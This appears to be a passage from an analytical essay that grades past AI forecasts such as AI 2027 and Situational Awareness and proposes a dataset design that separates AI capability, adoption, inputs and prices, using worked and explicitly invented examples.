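The 2026 edition of the survey closed to new answers on January 25. Its questions run to the end of 2026, so there are no final scores yet. Cotra's own forecasts for then include a top ECI score of 169 and combined annualized revenue of $110 billion for the same three labs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, still estimates that the ECI record is rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the record would rise from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June to about 170 by the end of December, so Cotra's ECI forecast looks close.

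Cotra's revenue forecast may be too low again. Anthropic's $17 billion in the third quarter amounts to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI was already at $25 billion a year early in the year. Together that is $93 billion, not counting any growth at OpenAI since then or at Anthropic after September. The result will probably still fall between $60 billion and $300 billion, her 20th and 80th percentiles.

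### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains enough dated numbers for its authors to check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from February, converts each result into a pace. At 100%, a quantity changed as fast as in the scenario, and at 50% it changed half as fast. The main results fall into different kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | In the scenario | What happened |
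|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, from a start of 72% |
| Frontier capability | METR's time horizon at 80% success grows rapidly | 66% or 104% of the expected pace |
| Revenue | The leading lab reaches an annualized $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Company value | The leading lab is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
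| Input | Computing power grows rapidly | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The time horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as on that graph and 104% as fast as in a central run of the underlying model.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best model gained 2.5 of the expected 13 points, or 19%. Someone judging capability by revenue would have thought AI was slightly ahead of the scenario, when it was far behind on this coding test. Results also varied between benchmarks. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the scenario's August 2025 predictions for a test of computer use came true in September.

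The group also calculated an overall pace. It came to 58–66% when each category of prediction counted equally, but 75% when each individual prediction did. The difference arises because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. An invented example with similar numbers shows how this works. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power ran at 95% of the expected pace and the other eight at 57.5%, and that computing power is one of five categories:

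| Method | Weight of computing power | Weight of everything else | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prediction counts equally | 7/15 | 8/15 | 75% |
| Each category counts equally | 1/5 | 4/5 | 65% |

Both rows show the same results with different weights. The group prefers to average by category because it is most uncertain about how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI.

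The choice of weights affects the forecast. In the scenario, a rapid takeoff to superintelligence begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff begins in December 2027, and at 75% it begins in August 2027. A forecaster who wants to date a capability milestone would do better to extend only the capability measures, leaving revenue and computing power out of the average.

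Grades for single categories can also mislead. The blog Second Thoughts reported that lab revenue was at 80% of the predicted pace. Lifland replied that the 80% was an average of the grades for revenue and company value, and that company value was at only 44%. If it was a simple average, revenue was at 116%, which means it had grown faster than predicted.

The category for AI's uplift to software research scored only 17%. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that this mostly reflects a wrong starting point, because the group concluded after publishing the scenario that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than it had thought. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 over the year, when it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.35. The true gain of 0.25 is 83% of the expected 0.3, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, the gain is only 0.05, or 17% of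 what was expected. Uplift is also hard to observe, so even the revised values are educated guesses.

Counting predictions instead of averaging them doesn't avoid the problem. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rates 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Nine can't be tested yet, and leaving them out raises the share to 61%. Also leaving out the 13 rated "emerging" raises it to 87%, because only four of the remaining 31 are rated as behind.

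### The August grades and the November forecasts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The increase since February doesn't show that progress had sped up, because the group had changed the set of predictions it scored. It had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one for SWE-bench Verified that had missed by a lot, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. The biggest miss in the new set was the prediction about public concern over AI, which had not risen in the poll the group used.

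Revenue had meanwhile moved further ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo argued on Second Thoughts that this mattered because lab revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". *AI 2027* predicted revenue and benchmark scores separately, and each prediction could be graded on its own. Counting fast revenue growth as evidence of fast capability growth requires a further assumption, which can introduce the second kind of error into the grading. In 2025 the two measures had pointed in opposite directions. Revenue had a limited effect on the overall grade, since it was only part of one category.

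The group's forecasts changed a great deal during the year. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, his median was November 2027. Lifland and colleagues reported medians of January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

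The forecasters' main new evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up in capability growth, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the forecasters used. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

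If METR is right, the August model badly underestimated the speed of capability growth. The forecasters had set up that model using revenue and two other quantities, so revenue may have contributed to the mistake, but they reached no firm conclusion about the cause. METR's evidence comes from only one company, and the 80% is a guess. METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are.

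In August, the forecasters graded overall AI progress as behind *AI 2027*. Less than three months later, in November, they described AI's acceleration of research as five months ahead of it. The two assessments are consistent because the August grade averaged many quantities, while the November comparison used only one.

### *Situational Awareness*

The benchmark predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) held up well, but revenue reached the levels it predicted later than forecast. Aschenbrenner expected AI models to outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. By mid-2026, GPT-5.4 had scored about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, though such a test leaves out much of what an employee does. Investment in data centers grew faster than the essay projected.

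Aschenbrenner extended a trend of AI revenue doubling every six months, which implied that a large technology company would be earning an annualized $100 billion from AI by about mid-2026. In spring 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion to $20 billion, so the forecast looked far too high.

Later figures make the error look smaller. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier. If it grew at a steady rate, annualized revenue was about $44 billion in June and $82 billion in September, and would have passed $100 billion in October, about four months late. The forecast was more than twice the true level at the due date, but revenue growing this fast doubles in a few months.

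There is strong evidence that Aschenbrenner's error was about one series, revenue, because the essay shows the calculation, which extrapolates from past revenue and doesn't derive sales from test scores. The size of the delay is less certain because it depends on an assumed growth rate within the quarter.

### When one series stands in for another

Clear cases of the second error are harder to find. Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy contains one, although both series involved describe technical progress. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra predicted spending and the price of computing power fairly well but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The true rate was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold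 improvement and the second a 243-fold one.

According to Alexander, the 30% came mainly from a study of how much less computing power newer methods needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, while methods for frontier AI were still advancing quickly. Cotra had applied the rate for an old task to frontier AI. She had said this rate was the part of her forecast she was least sure of.

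Another example comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. One miss, from 2024, was that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find a market. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025, according to the report. This is only one forecast with one sentence of reasoning, but it explicitly inferred what investors would do from how well the products would sell. Investors can keep funding robots that few people buy yet if they expect better ones later.

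### The expert-systems boom

In the 1980s, many companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known, XCON, checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts each machine needed. By the mid-1980s, it was saving the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that the AI industry's sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, with hundreds of companies. Governments also spent heavily. Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the American defense research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing program the next year.

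The systems' abilities did not grow nearly as fast. In a 1987 paper on maintaining XCON, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still worked well, but it was getting harder to update. Its rules also couldn't help with a medical diagnosis or a loan application, each of which needed a new system with its own rules. If a thousand firms each bought a system for one narrow job, sales would rise a thousandfold even if no system could do more than the first.

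Forecasts from the time overestimated technical progress and underestimated the chance of a downturn. The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project hoped to build machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures, but the project ended in 1992 without achieving this. At a 1984 meeting of American AI researchers, Drew McDermott described how the Japanese and American programs might fail within five years, after which startups would fail and research funding would dry up. He thought even a milder version of this was unlikely, but roughly that happened.

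The planners misjudged capability itself, expecting research to advance faster than it did. Many investors may have made the other mistake, taking rising sales as a sign that general machine intelligence was close. The evidence for the investors' mistake is much weaker, because nobody surveyed them and scored their answers.

The fall in sales, like the rise, was a poor guide to capability. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987. A major reason was that ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run the same kind of software for less. Manufacturers went out of business, but the programs could still do as much as before.

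## How a trend dataset can keep the two apart

In the 1980s, investors could follow AI companies' sales far more easily than the abilities of the systems those companies sold. Several organizations now publish figures on both, though some separate them better than others.

### Existing designs

Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* has three separate indices. The frontier index measures how many months a country's best model trails the world's best, the infrastructure index covers data center capacity, and the diffusion index measures the share of working-age people who use AI. Separate indices make it clear when a country leads on one and trails on another. According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, the United States led in infrastructure and frontier models at the end of 2025, but not in use. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in use but isn't one of the seven countries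 that Microsoft credits with frontier-level models.

The infrastructure index is the least clear of the three. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026) lists 53.7 gigawatts for the United States and 31.9 for China, together about 86% of what Microsoft calls "global compute", which implies about 100 gigawatts worldwide. But the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the capacity of AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts, so most of Microsoft's total probably serves ordinary computing, such as websites and email.

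Microsoft's update for the first quarter of 2026 has new figures for use but none for the other two indices, though it does discuss capability as a cause of the rise in use. Adoption in Japan grew by 3.4 percentage points in the quarter, which Microsoft partly attributes to models that work better in Japanese. On MMLU, the gap between English and Japanese scores shrank from 20 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 for GPT-4o. These scores are weak evidence for Microsoft's explanation, because the GPT-4o score dates from August 2024, well over a year before the surge, and Japan also had new national AI policies. Still, they show why a capability record should name the language of the test, since a model can improve much more for Japanese users than for English-speaking ones.

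Stanford HAI's report has separate chapters on test results and the economy. But its chapters on medicine, science and education each contain figures on both capability and use, because they group data by field. Its summary also mixes the two. The evidence for the first takeaway, that AI capability "is accelerating and reaching more people than ever", includes both benchmark scores and the 88% of organizations that use AI. Adoption could have reached 88% without any improvement in the models. Another takeaway lists the 53% from the survey of Americans alongside Microsoft's country estimates, as if they formed one series.

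Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries. The 2024 edition combined 42 indicators, including research papers, investment and policy, into one score. Users could also see the components and change their weights.

Epoch AI separates its data most strictly. According to a review of its work (Epoch AI, 2026), it keeps separate collections for benchmark results, models, chips, chip sales, data centers and companies. Its researchers estimate the data centers' computing power and construction dates from satellite images and building permits. However, the collections are hard to connect. A company's revenue covers all its models, while a benchmark score belongs to one, so nobody can tell from these data which model the money came from. Epoch also had the least data on use, and in January 2026 it was still only considering a larger program of polls on the subject.

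The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collects forecasts rather than measurements. It surveys a panel of experts in repeated rounds and has asked about AI progress and AI adoption in separate rounds. This lets researchers check whether people who expect fast progress also expect fast adoption, without adding the two answers together. But if the rounds are months apart, news in between may change what the experts think.

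### A record layout

A dataset can avoid most of these problems by labeling each series instead of each chapter. The labels capability, use, input and price are enough. The editor should choose the label based on what the source counted, not what people infer from it. For example, Microsoft counted 2.3 million code submissions associated with AI agents on GitHub in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025, and it links the growth to better coding models. The count still belongs under use, because it would also have risen if more programmers had started using the agents of 2025. Revenue also belongs under use, with a price series next to it.

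Capability rows need the most detail because they have to include the test conditions as well as the score. Those conditions include any AI judge used to grade the answers, which is easy to overlook. Costa cites research in which the same answers got different scores from a different judge. Testers can record most of these conditions. For example, a May 2026 US government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro reported the model's estimated ability along with the agent setup, token budget and cost.

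The sample row below uses a score that Gringras and Salahshoor cite for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Field | Capability row |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, "Thinking Max" setting |
| Release status | Public |
| Benchmark and version | SWE-bench Verified |
| Language | English instructions, Python code |
| Tools | Not stated |
| Inference budget | One attempt per task; tokens not stated |
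| Judge | The benchmark's automatic tests |
| Result | 80.8%, average of 25 trials |
| Source | Anthropic |

"Not stated" is better than an empty field, which could mean that the model had no tools or that nobody checked. Here, the editor would next check Anthropic's documentation for the missing entries.

A use row has different fields. This one is for Microsoft's worldwide estimate, using the method that Misra and colleagues describe.

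| Field | Use row |
|---|---|
| Population | People aged 15–64, worldwide |
| Period | January to March 2026 |
| What counts | Use of a generative AI product, estimated mainly from visits to listed sites |
| What doesn't count | AI features inside other software |
| Model tier | Free and paid together; models not stated |
| Value | 17.8% |
| Source | Microsoft |

The entry for what doesn't count matters because such details easily get lost when other people republish a figure. In April 2026, Our World in Data titled its chart of Microsoft's estimates *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools*. By May, the title was *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, which omits that the figure covers only selected tools.

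Input and price rows can share a layout. The price figure is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for a test of difficult science questions.

| Field | Input row | Price row |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Power capacity of AI data centers | Price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond |
| Coverage | Worldwide | Lowest price from any provider |
| Period | Latest figure in the 2026 AI Index | April 2024 to November 2025 |
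| Purpose | Training and inference together | Inference |
| Value | 29.6 gigawatts | Falls 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) |
| Source | Stanford HAI | Gundlach and colleagues |

Every row also needs two dates, one for when the figure was true and one for when someone published it, because a lab may publish a model's scores months after finishing the model. Corrections should go in as new rows, so that a forecaster can see what people knew at any time. Figures that combine several kinds of data, such as a price adjusted for quality, belong in a separate table that includes their formulas.

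### Tokens near the frontier

With separate tables, an analyst can still combine capability and use for a stated purpose. One such purpose is to find out how much AI use runs on models close to the best. Let F be the highest ECI score among the models that customers can use on a given date. For a band of k points,

near-frontier share = tokens on models that score at least F − k ÷ all tokens

Gringras and Salahshoor measure the same distance from the frontier, in ECI points, for the models in academic papers. In this invented example, the band is 5 points wide and the monthly token counts are in trillions:

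| Model | ECI | January | February, when E comes out | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 156 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 148 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| D | 140 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| E | 164 | | 0 | 60 |
| All models | | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Near-frontier share | | 25% | 10% | 40% |

In February the share falls from 25% to 10%, although no customer has changed anything, because model E raises the cutoff from 155 to 159, which excludes model B. The share shows how closely customers follow the frontier. An analyst should therefore also publish the number of tokens on models above a fixed score, to show how much use takes place at a given level of ability. With a cutoff of 155, that number is 50 trillion in January and February and 160 trillion in June.

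Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate. A much narrower band would often sort models by measurement error, since the 90% interval for a recent model such as GPT-5.5 Pro is about six points wide. Token share can exaggerate how often people use near-frontier models. If these models use five times as many tokens per request as other models, their 40% share of tokens in June amounts to only about 12% of requests.

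### From first appearance to use by firms

The other linking measure is the delay between a capability's first appearance and its use by a set share of firms:

delay = date when q% of firms use AI for a task − date when an AI system first did the task to a stated standard

Suppose the task is to find the risky clauses in a contract as reliably as an experienced lawyer, and q is 10. The dates below are invented.

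| Event | Date | Months since the previous event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's model first meets the standard | March 2026 | | Capability table |
| Customers can use a model that meets it | June 2026 | 3 | Capability table |
| The cost falls below $5 per contract | December 2026 | 6 | Price table |
| 10% of law firms use AI for the task | February 2028 | 14 | Use table |

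Firms spent 9 months of the 23-month delay waiting for a release and a lower price, assuming $5 was the most they would pay. The other 14 months went on things like training staff, settling who is liable for mistakes and changing how lawyers work. A forecaster who expects faster releases and cheaper chips has a reason to shorten the 9 months but not the 14.

An average of such delays is misleading if it leaves out the unfinished ones. Suppose firms reached the 10% mark on three tasks after 12, 18 and 23 months, and are still below it on two others after 30 and 33 months. The three finished delays average about 18 months, which is too low. The median of all five is 23 months, however long the last two take.

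The delay can also be negative, because firms may adopt AI for a task before any system does it well. Some lawyers, for example, used chatbots for legal research when the chatbots still invented court cases. The measure also requires capability and use to be defined for the same task. A bar exam score doesn't show that a model can check contracts, and a survey of whether firms use AI at all doesn't show what they use it for.

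### Six items for a dated forecast

In the audit, Costa asks anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a milestone to report at least six things. The table gives invented examples for a forecast of when AI will check contracts reliably.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact target and the population it covers | Share of risky clauses found in English commercial contracts |
| The benchmark, its version, changes to its questions and how old scores relate to new ones | Version 2, linked to version 1 through 25 models that took both |
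| The model, agent setup, tools, judge and inference budget | A named model with document search, up to 1 million tokens, graded by two lawyers |
| The cases where both the predictor and the outcome are known, and how the forecaster treats missing data | Training compute and scores for 12 models; a range of estimates for 8 others |
| Where the data come from, how far the sources depend on one another, and any independent repeats | Two groups ran the test separately |
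| A test on past data, with the method fixed in advance | Fit to scores up to 2026, then check against 2027 |

For the fifth item, Costa calculates how many equally represented sources would be as concentrated as the real ones:

effective sources = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of all sources)

In the audit, 16 sources supplied 71 findings, but METR accounted for 52 of them, so the effective number of sources was only 1.85. If each source had supplied the same number of findings, the effective number would have been 16.

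For the last item, Costa recommends scoring rules that reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they actually believe, or a check on whether their ranges contain the results as often as they should, which for 90% intervals is about nine times in ten. The check should continue after the benchmark changes, because a method that predicted scores well on one version may fail on the next.

A forecast of use needs the same items, with a survey in place of the benchmark, plus the wording of the survey question and any change in the sample. Reporting these details lets other people find out where an inaccurate forecast went wrong, though it doesn't make a forecast accurate.

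### The case for and against one number

A single number is easy for busy policymakers to follow and to compare between countries. Combining measurements also helps because the errors in separate tests partly cancel out, as they do in the ECI. But all the ECI's tests are meant to measure ability, and researchers can check the index by how well it predicts individual scores. They have no similar check for an index that adds test scores to user numbers, so its weights depend on its designers' opinion about what matters.

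Microsoft's figures from 2025 show how much the weights can change a ranking. Take the seven countries with frontier-level models and add the United Arab Emirates. Give each country a frontier score that falls from 100 for no lag to 0 for a lag of 12 months or more, and give the Emirates 0. Then give each a use score equal to its adoption rate as a percentage of the Emirates' 59.4%. The rankings among the eight countries are:

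| Weight on frontier and use | United States | China | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 1st | 4th | 7th |
| 50% and 50% | 1st | 7th | 3rd |
| 25% and 75% | 3rd | 8th | 1st |

All three rows use the same data. The overall grades for *AI 2027* changed with the weights in the same way.

Policymakers also can't tell from a combined number how to respond when it rises. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends matching decisions to the relevant evidence. Safety measures should respond to new capabilities, while employment policy can respond to job losses and changes in productivity. The review therefore favors following several imperfect signals over seeking one definitive measure. It also warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

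Composite scores make sense when the user sets the weights for a particular purpose. A company choosing a country for a new office may care about both local researchers and local customers, and can decide how much of one it would give up for the other. A government could instead follow two headline figures, such as the ECI record and the share of its population that uses AI, and consult the full tables when either changes unexpectedly.

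### Flattering totals and missing fields

Companies choose which totals to publish and when, so the published figures may be unrepresentative. Suppose a company's sales grow by 10%, 30%, 15% and 25% in four quarters, and it announces only the two best results. The published figures average 27.5%, while the average for all four quarters is 20%. An editor can't recover the missing figures but can record when each series last appeared, so that readers notice if a company stops publishing one.

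Data from outsiders, such as card issuers and routing services, avoid some of this problem, but outsiders can have interests of their own. Microsoft, for example, sells AI products and also estimates how many people use AI. However, it publishes its method and a data file, which lets other researchers check the work.

Data on inference budgets and model tiers is harder to obtain, and AI developers have become less open. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in the latest edition. They propose a 13-item checklist for researchers who test AI models, and they want journals to enforce it and funders to require it. That would improve academic papers but wouldn't oblige a company to reveal which models its customers use.

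When a field is missing, an analyst can often give a range. Suppose a service handles 200 trillion tokens, of which 60 trillion run on near-frontier models, 90 trillion on older ones and 50 trillion on models it doesn't name. The near-frontier share is then between 30% and 55%. This range may be too wide for a forecast, but it doesn't rely on assuming that the unnamed models resemble the named ones.

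Labs have reasons to keep such data private. The RAND review suggests that labs may fear helping competitors or attracting regulation if they share data on how far AI automates AI research. It proposes voluntary commitments across the industry or sharing agreements arranged by governments. The same approach could work for tokens. Each lab could tell a statistics agency in confidence how many tokens it served in each of a few broad bands of capability, and the agency would publish only the totals. But there are so few large labs that each could subtract its own figures from the totals and learn a good deal about the others, so the agency might have to round the totals or publish them late.

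### What public data can support now

Researchers could already build all four tables, with gaps, and a limited version of the near-frontier share.

| Part of the dataset | Public data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Epoch AI's benchmark data, METR's time horizons | Tools and budgets for many scores; results from unreleased models |
| Use | Microsoft's country estimates, Gallup polls, Census surveys | Model tier; use for specific tasks |
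| Input | Epoch AI's data on chips and data centers, company accounts | How labs divide computing power between research and customers |
| Price | Published price lists | Discounts for large customers |
| Near-frontier share | OpenRouter's token counts by model | Token counts by model for the labs' own products |
| Delay before use by firms | Dates of published test results | Repeated surveys about specific tasks |

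Filling some of the gaps doesn't require AI companies to disclose anything. Costa proposes repeatedly testing the same group of open-weight models. Their weights stay fixed, so if their scores change by more than chance would explain, the test or its setup must have changed. Statistics agencies could also add questions about particular tasks, such as checking contracts, to the business surveys they already run. Researchers depend on AI companies for token counts by model and the results of unreleased systems.
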